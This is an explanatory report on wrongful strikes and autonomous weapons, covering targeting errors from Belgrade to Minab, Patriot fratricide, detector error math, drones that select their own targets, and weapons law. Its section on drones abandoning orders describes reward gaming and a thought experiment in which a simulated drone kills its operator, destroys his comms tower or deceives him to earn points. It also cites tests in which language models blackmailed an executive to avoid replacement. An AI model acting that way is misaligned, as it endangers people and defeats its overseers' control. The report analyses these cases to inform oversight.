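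One officer, who had no part in the operation, nearly prevented the strike. He remembered that the agency's headquarters was a block from the chosen building. On 4 May he called the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his memory, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the target was on that night's list, called Naples again and heard that the aircraft was already on its way. The staff in Europe thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it wasn't the headquarters.

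The bomber had a crew on board, so headquarters could presumably still have called off the attack. A recall needs a working radio link, but it also needs someone to notice the mistake, reach the right commander and be understood. Cutting the link after launch would have made even a clear warning useless.

Not everyone believed the official account. Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* called it goofy, and China did not accept the American apology. Tenet was also describing his own agency's failure. But the House Intelligence Committee interviewed the officers on both ends of the phone calls, and its chairman said nobody involved had believed the target was the embassy.

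### Old target data in Minab

The Belgrade coordinates were wrong from the start. In the Iranian town of Minab, the United States appears to have attacked a school in a building that had once been part of a military base.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an Iranian school and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary findings that the school had once been part of the neighbouring Iranian base and that officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

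The Pentagon has not published the full investigation. In October, its officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about the investigation comes from anonymous officials.

Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The US government rejected the mission's report. Commercial satellite images show the building's change of use. By 2017, walls and entrances separated the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch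 and play markings on the ground.

As in Belgrade, someone had noticed the problem. One analyst recorded the changes to the site in 2019, the Los Angeles Times reports, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site remained classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility for seven more years.

Planners then entered it and other possible targets into Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from more than 150 sources. Maven took minutes to do much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the investigation said some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software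 had caused the strike.

CNN's sources gave a different account, repeated in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did produce alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may describe different programs or different staff. The difference matters because better software can supply a missing warning but does much less when people decide to ignore one. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and it has reportedly found some.

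A civilian-protection team might also have caught the error, but the Pentagon had cut the team at the responsible command from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. The Los Angeles Times notes it is unclear whether a review would have been enough.

Old data becomes a serious problem when a target list is long. If a share *h* of listed buildings passes into civilian use each year, the share that has changed after *n* years without a check is

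1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

If half a percent of buildings changed each year, a rate invented for illustration, about 4.4% would have changed after nine years, or 44 on a list of 1,000. Checking the list within the past year would cut this to about five. Nobody has published the real rate, but even a low one produces many wrong targets if a force uses old records to attack a thousand places in a day.

A recall order would probably not have saved the school, since no published account suggests that anyone doubted the target while the missiles were in flight. Live video of the site might have shown children in the yard. But a missile can fly to stored coordinates without anyone watching the site, so there may be no live video unless planners arrange for it.

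### When the weapon misses

A weapon can also have the right target and fail to reach it. Guided weapons scatter around the aim point because of small errors in measurement and steering. If the errors are equally likely in every direction and follow the usual bell curve, and half the weapons land within a distance *R*, then the share that lands farther away than *r* is

2^(−(*r*/*R*)²)

RUSI gives an *R* of 5 metres for JDAM bombs with satellite navigation, which means about 6% would miss by more than 10 metres. Without satellite navigation, it gives an *R* of 30 metres, and about 15% would miss by more than 50 metres, which could mean hitting the house next door.

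Ordinary scatter can't explain a strike 300 metres from the intended building. Even with *R* at 30 metres, the formula gives a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of a miss at least that large. But the formula does not cover breakdowns such as a stuck fin or a failed receiver, which can send a bomb much further astray than scatter would and probably cause most large misses.

As weapons become more accurate, bad target data is likely to cause a larger share of wrongful strikes. Porter Goss, who chaired the House committee's hearing on Belgrade, asked whether smart bombs without good intelligence were really just "dumb bombs". They can be worse in one respect, because a smart bomb aimed at the wrong building is more likely to hit it than a dumb bomb is.

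### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Unlike the weapons in Belgrade and Minab, the Patriot, an American air defence system, has no fixed target and has to identify objects. MIT Technology Review explains that the Patriot's computers classify what its radar detects, display it to the crew as icons, and exchange coded signals with friendly aircraft to identify them.

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British defence ministry's accident summary, quoted by The Register (2004), the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 as its pilot, Nathan White, was flying back to his aircraft carrier. The two incidents killed three aircrew.

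The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries had classified one of the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The board blamed several problems. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars, so a crew could have to rely almost entirely on its own screen. The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained crews to trust the software.

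That approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, which gives a crew very little time to think. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

Others who examined the shootdowns emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty identification transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and fired in perceived self-defence, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. A British minister's report described inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. According to a US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the operators' ability to keep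 track of everything else in the sky.

These explanations are compatible. The software misclassified an aircraft, the system that should have corrected the error failed, and the crew had learned not to question the result. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and only the summary of its report is public. But the case shows that having people at the controls is a weak safeguard if their training and equipment give them little reason to question the machine's output.

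### Why most of a detector's matches can be wrong

When real targets are rare, even a very small error rate can account for many of a weapon's attacks. Patriots wrongly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about 1 in 20,000. The rate per observation would be even lower, because the Defense Science Board thought the roughly 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Yet two of the 11 missiles and aircraft that Patriots fired at in these accounts, or 18%, were friendly.

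The same thing happens when a drone searches for a target class on the ground. Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 20 are true targets. The drone's detector finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It finds 19 targets and raises about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,980), so only 19 of its roughly 119 matches, about 16%, are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are true targets, *s* the share of targets the detector finds and *f* the share of other objects it wrongly flags, then

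share of matches that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The figure is more worrying for a single-use drone because it attacks only once. If the drone meets the objects in random order and attacks its first match, it will examine an average of only 84 objects before it attacks, with an 84% chance of choosing the wrong one. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the detector finds 95% of targets and correctly rejects 99% of other objects.

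| Change to the example | True matches | False alarms | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Detector finds every target | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Area of 500 objects that contains all 20 targets | 19 | 5 | 80% |
| Area of 1,000 objects that contains 2 targets | 2 | 10 | 16% |
| Person approves 95% of true matches and 10% of false ones | 18 | 10 | 64% |
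| Same person, with the area of 500 objects | 18 | 0.5 | 97% |

Cutting false alarms helps far more than finding more of the real targets. A developer can usually cut them by raising the detector's confidence threshold, though the drone then overlooks more real targets. The 1% false-alarm rate also has to hold in combat. A detector tested on clear pictures of empty fields may do far worse in a smoky town, and decoys are meant to cause false alarms.

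A smaller search area makes each match more reliable only if it leaves out a larger share of the bystanders than of the targets. If a commander cuts the area to a tenth of its size and the numbers of bystanders and targets also fall to a tenth, there are fewer false alarms in total, but each match is as likely to be wrong as before. To choose an area that makes matches more reliable, the commander needs good intelligence about where the targets are.

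Fixed-target weapons benefit most from this. If the drone accepts a camera match only within 50 metres of the stored coordinates, it may have just ten objects to choose from, one of them the fuel tank. At the same error rates, about 91% of its matches would be right. But if planners send it to the wrong place, there may be no lawful target within those 50 metres, and every match will be wrong no matter how good the detector is. That may have happened at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

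How much human review helps depends on how well the reviewer can tell real targets from false alarms. A tired reviewer who approves 80% of false alarms raises the share of matches that are correct only from 16% to 18%. The reviewer, like the second officer who checks a mission file, catches more errors with an independent view of the target.

### Do machines make fewer mistakes than people?

Some people argue that critics hold autonomous weapons to an unfair standard. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best known of those who argue that machines could eventually do better than soldiers. A machine does not get tired, frightened or angry. It also does not need to protect itself, so designers could make it wait for better evidence when a soldier would shoot first.

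Three cases support him. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members who believed they were under attack reported that it was descending. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification, even though the drone's crew had live video. In Iraq in 2003, the pilot of an American fighter fired on a Patriot battery he believed was an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked his aircraft first.

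The Patriot's record supports arguments both for and against automation. It intercepted at least eight of the nine Iraqi missiles it engaged, and probably the ninth, a task for which crews need a great deal of automation. It also classified two friendly aircraft as missiles. People with time and a good view do not usually mistake a returning jet for a ballistic missile, though a frightened crew might have made the same mistake unaided. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, so it did not want to leave the decision to the software, at least in a crowded sky.

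These cases don't show whether people or software err less often, because they are all failures and nobody has counted the correct decisions made under similar conditions. A fair comparison would give trained operators and the software the same scenes and the same few seconds to decide, then count both missed targets and wrongful attacks. Some operators would need to be short of sleep, and some scenes would need to contain smoke, damaged vehicles and decoys. The comparison would also need to include people working with the software, since a crew that defers to a machine can lose the benefit of its own judgement. Published tests like this are hard to find for weapons in use. Rob Lee observed that automatic recognition on Russian drones still makes many errors, which is a reason to doubt current systems, but he did not compare them with human pilots.

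Average error rates also don't reflect Scharre's concern about flaws that identical machines share. Machines that erred half as often as people could still be more dangerous if all their errors happened at once.

Arkin's argument is weaker for a fixed-target weapon, because the people who choose its target are usually far from the fighting. In Belgrade an intelligence officer used the wrong method, and Tenet explicitly refused to blame time pressure. In Minab the planners were in a hurry but not under fire. A drone feels no stress, but one that flies to stored coordinates without using a camera would still have accurately hit the same wrong targets.

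## When does a machine choose its own target?

In Belgrade and Minab, people picked the buildings. A commander can also leave that choice to the weapon by changing the order from "strike this fuel tank" to "strike any fuel tank in this area". A person still sets the type of target and the area, but software selects which object the drone flies into.

### A weapon that listens for radar

Weapons have worked this way for decades. Israel Aerospace Industries first tested the Harpy in 1989 and has sold it to South Korea, India and China, among others. The Harpy is a small propeller-driven aircraft with a 32 kg warhead, built to destroy air-defence radars. According to TechRadar, it can attack radars whose locations nobody knew at launch.

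Before launch, the crew loads the Harpy with a search area and a description of the radars to destroy. The Harpy flies there and circles while its receiver listens for radar pulses. If the pulses match the description, the Harpy works out which direction they come from and dives towards their source. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy can pull up and resume the search. None of this requires a neural network, because the software only compares a few measurements with a stored list. But the crew does not know which radar the Harpy will hit, or whether the strike will come in ten minutes or two hours.

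### Why "radar" is a narrower class than "truck"

A radar has to transmit to be of any use, and its pulses have features that a receiver can measure, such as their frequency, their length and the time between them. An air defence radar has a combination of these that few other transmitters share. Suppose the search area contains 200 other transmitters, and one in ten of them matches the stored description on any one feature. If the features are independent, only one in 1,000 matches on all three, so the Harpy can expect 0.2 false matches in the whole area. (Radars that do similar jobs resemble each other, so the real number would be higher.)

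A camera recognises a truck by its shape, which is weak evidence of who owns it. If the area contains 200 trucks and 20 belong to the army, a perfect truck detector will find all 200, and 180 of its matches will be civilian. The detector has made no mistakes, but its target class is too wide. This differs from the problem of false alarms outnumbering correct matches when real targets are rare.

If *q* is the share of matches that really belong to the class and *m* is the share of the class that is military, then

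share of matches that are military = *q* × *m*

ignoring the few military objects that the detector finds by mistake. For a radar with *q* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.95, the result is about 86%. For trucks with *q* = 0.99 and *m* = 0.1, it is about 10%, and even perfect recognition would barely raise it.

The class "person" is wider still. A camera may detect a uniform or a rifle, but the law also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and they can look much like those still fighting. A radar crew can take its radar out of the target class by switching off the transmitter, but a wounded soldier has no comparable way to leave the class "person".

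A radar's signal identifies the type of transmitter but not its surroundings, so the Harpy's receiver cannot distinguish a radar in a field from one beside a hospital. If both sides in a war own the same model, the signal may not show whose radar it is. An enemy can also set up a cheap decoy that transmits copies of a radar's pulses.

### What the person who launches it no longer knows

The step from one object to a class is not a single jump. The drone bound for the fuel depot could receive any of these orders:

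| Order | What the person has fixed | What the software settles in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the tank at these coordinates | The object, the place and roughly the time | The steering |
| Strike a fuel tank at this depot | The depot, the kind of object and roughly the time | Which tank |
| Strike any fuel tank in this ten-kilometre box | The kind of object and the limits of the search | Which tank, where in the box and when |
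| Strike anything in this box | The limits of the search | What kind of object to hit, as well as which one, where and when |

Not knowing which tank a drone will hit matters most for the people near the target. Before an attack, a commander has to consider who might be hurt, and that depends on the tank. Suppose the box contains 40 fuel tanks, 4 of them next to houses. A drone that picks a tank at random has a 10% chance of hitting one of those four. If 20 drones each pick independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one hits a tank next to a house. The commander can calculate these odds but can't tell which drone will do so, and therefore can't stop it.

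The staff could instead inspect all 40 tanks before launch and exclude those four. They would then have approved a list of 36 tanks, which restores most of what they had lost. This works for fuel tanks because they don't move. Trucks drive in and out of the box, so a list of approved trucks may be out of date before the drone arrives.

### The Swedish test

In January 2026, software chose a drone's target in a test on a snow-covered range at Karlskoga, Sweden. The test was part of ALMA, a programme run by the arms company BAE Systems Bofors with software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. It searched for about 200 seconds and finished the mission in under 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

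Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how software ranked targets in a strike demonstration at Karlskoga, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test. The software recognised missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. It used a weighted formula to score every object it had detected, kept a ranked list of them and steered towards whichever was at the top.

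A simplified version multiplies an object's value, which a person sets before the flight, by the detector's confidence. If a radar vehicle is worth 10 and the detector is 50% confident, it scores 5. If a command vehicle is worth 6 and the detector is 90% confident, it scores 5.4, so the drone heads for the command vehicle. If a better view then raises the detector's confidence in the radar vehicle to 60%, that vehicle scores 6 and the drone changes course without anyone choosing the new target.

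The January test is good evidence that software on a small drone can select a target and attack it, but it is little help in estimating how often such software would be right in a war. One success is not enough to calculate an error rate, and a test range has no milk tankers or refugees to mistake for targets. The testers had also set the parameters in advance. Tom's Hardware describes them as parameters for attacking an armoured engineering vehicle, so the drone may have just found the kind of object it had been set to prefer. TechRadar reports that BAE's press release about the event does not mention the strike.

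### Claims from Libya and Ukraine

Evidence that a weapon has chosen its own target in combat is much weaker. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on the 2020 fighting in Libya between the government in Tripoli and the forces of commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter with a warhead. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data connection, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

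Many newspapers reported this as the first time a robot had autonomously killed someone, but the panel did not claim that. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, and it published no log or video of an attack without an operator. STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it does not establish how it was used there, because an operator can also control the drone.

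Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer and senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, made a bolder claim in New Scientist on 10 June 2026. He described a test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their links, searched for targets and attacked without any human input, according to Small Wars Journal.

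"We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Piloted drones later flew over the area, and the Ukrainians concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If the account is true, this order was the widest in the table because it specified no target class. Kokhanovskyy is a named source with relevant knowledge, so his account is better than a rumour. But he works in the industry whose products he was describing, he spoke at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. The drones had no link, so nobody watched the attacks. Chasiv Yar was under constant fire at the time, so a later flight over the area could not easily show which weapon had killed a soldier or destroyed a truck.

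In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia was using the V2U, a small attack drone, in the Sumy region and that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (OECD, 2025), an AI-written database entry, summarises the claim. Investigators have V2U hardware to examine, and TechSpot reports that the drone contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American chip company Nvidia, mounted on a Chinese circuit board.

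The computer is good evidence that the V2U can process images in flight, but it could also be used to track a target marked by an operator during the final approach, or to match scenes on the way to fixed coordinates. The claim that the V2U selects targets depends on Ukrainian intelligence, which is well placed to know but serves one side in the war. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, says Russia used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, according to Gwara Media (2026).

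Digital Trends reports that Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets, using them against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Ukraine's former defence minister said those tests had not killed any civilians.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is better documented than any of these combat claims. It involved a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone built from plywood and simple parts. A pilot normally flies it by radio link. According to Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, Beskrestnov warned on 3 July that Russia had begun using an autonomous version "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia, but he gave no number.

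Three days later, about six drones flew into the city. Russian operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contacting an operator, and none transmitted a radio signal. A New York Times investigation, published on 24 August, reconstructed the attack from interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and investigators. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* gives one of the fullest summaries.

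As one of the drones approached the station, its software selected an object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. It struck the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, later died of their injuries.

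The regional administration first said that a drone had hit the station grounds, damaging cars and wounding nine people, including an eight-year-old boy, according to the Ukrainian news site RegioNews. That may have been a mistake, or it may describe another drone in the group, since Meduza's *NYT* (2026) says several of them exploded during the attack.

In an interview the day after the strike, published in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov described how such a drone navigates. The autonomous Molniya has no control channel or satellite navigation. It works out its position from camera images and follows a route to a point that someone chose before launch. There, a neural network, usually the widely used detector YOLOv5, searches for a target.

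If the investigators are right, the three people died because the drone flew into a wall on its way to the propane tanks, which the software may have recognised correctly. A box around an object in an image gives the object's direction but does not show whether the path to it is clear. Russian operators had already decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. A pilot might have seen the wall in time, or might have hit the station squarely and killed more people.

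### What the wreckage proves

The evidence is strongest on the hardware. Some of the drones failed to explode, and Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two of them. The Insider reports that the reporters photographed an Nvidia computer inside each one, and that Nvidia confirmed the photographs showed its Jetson Orin. The company says it does not sell the computer in Russia, although resellers do. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. It is reasonable to assume that this drone was built like the two in the photographs, since they took part in the same attack, but the photographs do not prove it.

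The strongest sign that the drone was built to choose its own target is code that Ukrainian officials say specialists found on its Nvidia module, listing the kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. The officials say the module was not encrypted and also held pictures of the terrain, which would help the drone stay on its route. A weapon sent to a fixed point needs the pictures but has little use for a list of target classes. No independent specialist seems to have published an analysis of the code. The module itself is weaker evidence. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, called it the "best evidence" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, according to Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?*, but a Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars and has many uses, including on drones whose targets people choose.

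Ukrainian officials infer from these findings that nobody was flying the drone, and the inference is strong. The drone had no antenna, so it could not have received radio commands. A fibre-optic cable could have carried commands instead, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia was testing a fibre-optic Molniya that same month. But a cable needs a spool, which no account of the wreckage mentions, and a pilot with a live picture would not need stored pictures of the terrain.

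They also infer that the software selected its target during this flight, which is harder to show. The code shows which objects the drone could recognise but doesn't record what it recognised that day. Hitting a propane tank in the middle of a large station would have supported the claim, but the drone hit a wall. The idea that it was aiming at propane tanks is therefore a guess based on the list of classes and on what stands at a petrol station. A log of the boxes the detector drew in its last few seconds would settle the question, if the software kept one and the memory survived. On the published evidence, the drone most likely selected its own target, but this has not been proved to the standard a court would want.

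Bondar told the Times that the strike was the first documented case of a *Russian* drone with fully autonomous targeting killing *civilians*. Her claim is consistent with Kokhanovskyy's account, in which Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers two years earlier.

Investigators may have less to examine in the next case. Beskrestnov said that an autonomous Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia in July had a separate circuit that sets off an explosion when someone opens the top cover. If Russia also starts encrypting the computers, investigators may find only a camera and a burnt circuit board, with no antenna, which is also what a fixed-target drone that navigates by camera would leave.

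### Could a drone abandon its orders?

After the strike, Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, said that machines were making decisions to strike and that in a few years people would be living in the film *Terminator*, according to Interia. In the film, a military computer network classifies all people as a threat and tries to exterminate them. A drone picking one propane tank out of several is very different, although news reports often describe both as a machine "deciding".

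Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy any fuel tank in a given area, and it dives on the smallest one. This is selection within a class, and the order allowed it, though the commander may be disappointed with the choice. A drone can follow such an order and still kill the wrong people, for example if the class includes a farmer's tank.

A badly specified goal produces a different kind of failure. The software follows its instructions or scoring rule exactly, but the people who wrote them wanted something else. In a well-known example from 2016, the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which the game gave for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to drive in circles, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players did on average, but it never finished the race.

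A mild form of this problem has occurred in a real weapon. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado after the system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. British investigators found that the system's rules for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world and were much broader than the threat in Iraq required. The computer applied the rules it was given, but they covered an aircraft they should have excluded.

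A weapon with aims of its own would pursue something that nobody had asked for, deliberately or by mistake. It might fly past every fuel tank in its search area to reach something else, or resist a recall because staying in the air served its own goal. To do this, its software would need to represent a goal that was not in its orders, plan how to achieve it, and keep pursuing it as circumstances changed.

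### The simulated drone that killed its operator

The most famous story of a disobedient weapon comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI testing for the US Air Force, who told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes told it not to attack. The drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. After its trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using to stop it.

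The story spread around the world in early June. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The reasoning holds up, as an example shows. Suppose ten missile sites are worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them.

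| What the drone does | 10 points for every site destroyed | The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 10 points for every approved site destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, then attacks every site | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower, then attacks every site | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Programs trained by reinforcement learning try many actions and come to favour those that earn the most points. Under the original rule, disobedience earns 30 more points than obedience. The penalty makes killing the operator lose more points than it gains, but the drone can still get around it by attacking the tower, and the trainers would have to foresee every other such workaround. The rule in the last column works better because the drone earns nothing without the operator's approval. But it could still earn up to 30 extra points by misleading the operator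 into approving the three forbidden sites, for example by reporting doubtful targets as certain.

The drone's behavior depends on both the scoring rule and its default when it receives no signal. In the story, silence from the operator counts as permission, so destroying the tower lets the drone attack. If the drone needed a signed approval before each attack, destroying the tower would not enable an attack. The drawback, a familiar one for such weapons, is that an enemy could also stop the attack by jamming the signal.

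In the thought experiment, the simulated drone pursues a badly specified goal. It attacks its operator only because doing so earns more points under the rule its trainers set. The story is often wrongly retold as one about a machine turning against its masters for reasons of its own.

### What is on record

Weapons that select a target within a class are well documented. The Harpy's designers built it to do this, the Swedish drone did it on a test range, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia probably did it in a city. The documented failures from badly specified goals are of the milder kind, in which people write too broad a rule, as they did for the Patriot. There is no public record of a fielded weapon that found an unforeseen way to satisfy its scoring rule and used it against its own operator, or of any weapon that formed its own aims.

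Such a case could be kept secret, but the way the software works is a better reason to doubt that one exists. A detector like YOLOv5 processes each image separately, and nothing in it represents the operator, the war or the drone's own survival. Scaleout's system does store a target's last known position and flies there if the camera loses sight of it, but it uses this memory only to pursue targets on its ranked list. Interia reports that Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia as a preprogrammed tool, trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects.

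This reassurance covers only software of that kind. A program that can plan many steps ahead and reason about the people supervising it can go wrong in more ways. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests in which language models handled a fictional company's email, which included messages showing that an executive planned to replace them. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail him. Researchers disagree about whether this reflected a lasting aim or a role that the scenario prompted the models to play, and the tests did not involve weapons. But a military that put such a model in charge of a drone could no longer rely on its software being unable to form a plan against its operator.

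## What do law and military policy require, and who answers for a redirected weapon?

No treaty specifically requires an army to protect its weapons from hijacking. The general law of armed conflict still applies, and some countries have added their own rules. The American rules are among the most detailed any government has published.

### What the Pentagon asks for

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it applies to an American drone with one fixed target. It lists hacking, jamming, deception and degraded communications among the causes of failure. The armed services must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but the directive sets no number and does not require the lowest possible risk.

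A weapon's protection against tampering must match the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. The services must test the weapon against an enemy who adapts, repeat the cyber tests during development, and watch for changes in use that call for new tests. Only weapons that use AI must also resist spoofing and adversarial attacks. A simple drone that follows satellite coordinates has to meet just the general standard, although spoofing threatens it at least as much.

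Under the directive, a weapon must also end its attack or get further input from an operator if it can't complete the attack within the time and area its commander intended. A drone that accepts no orders after launch can't get that input, so it has to be able to stop by itself. This rule helps against delays but less against false satellite signals, because a drone with a false position may calculate that it is still inside its permitted area.

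The first version of the directive, from 2012, had a plainer rule for lost links. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft lost contact, it could not attack a target that no authorised person had selected. The 2023 version omits this rule. A drone intended to attack such targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous and would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, while a fixed-target drone needs neither approval.

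Developers do not always follow the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines were a 2021 memo, not binding rules. But a military that does not monitor its weapons is unlikely to notice tampering.

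In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered in June that the directive be updated by 3 September. No update seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. CSIS notes that the memorandum also sets the directive's first fixed revision schedule, with a review every year.

The push to update the policy came mainly from the growth of autonomous weapons. The administration wanted $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, about 240 times the group's current annual budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators that the policy "absolutely needs updating" because of new capabilities, enemy threats and lessons from the war with Iran. The targeting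 doctrine approved in April already describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to NDTV.

The June memorandum could still affect recall. Under it, the military's AI systems should be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has no link after launch. However, the memorandum is about AI in general, and a drone that flies to stored coordinates may not contain any AI.

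### Guiding principle (f)

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on 11 guiding principles. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire new weapons based on technology in this area should consider physical security, safeguards including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risk that terrorists will get hold of the weapon or that it will spread.

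A state can satisfy the principle by considering a better defence and rejecting it as too expensive, and no state has a legal duty to do even that. The principle may also not cover a drone with one fixed target, since a person selected the target. It may be most useful as evidence, because a government that had agreed to it would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen hacking or spoofing.

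### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia, Ukraine and Britain are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews anyway, including when a military service modifies a weapon.

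Under the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, reviewers need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. But where an enemy spoofs satellite signals every day, false signals are part of the weapon's normal operating conditions. This weakens the argument a government could make that hijacking is misuse by someone else.

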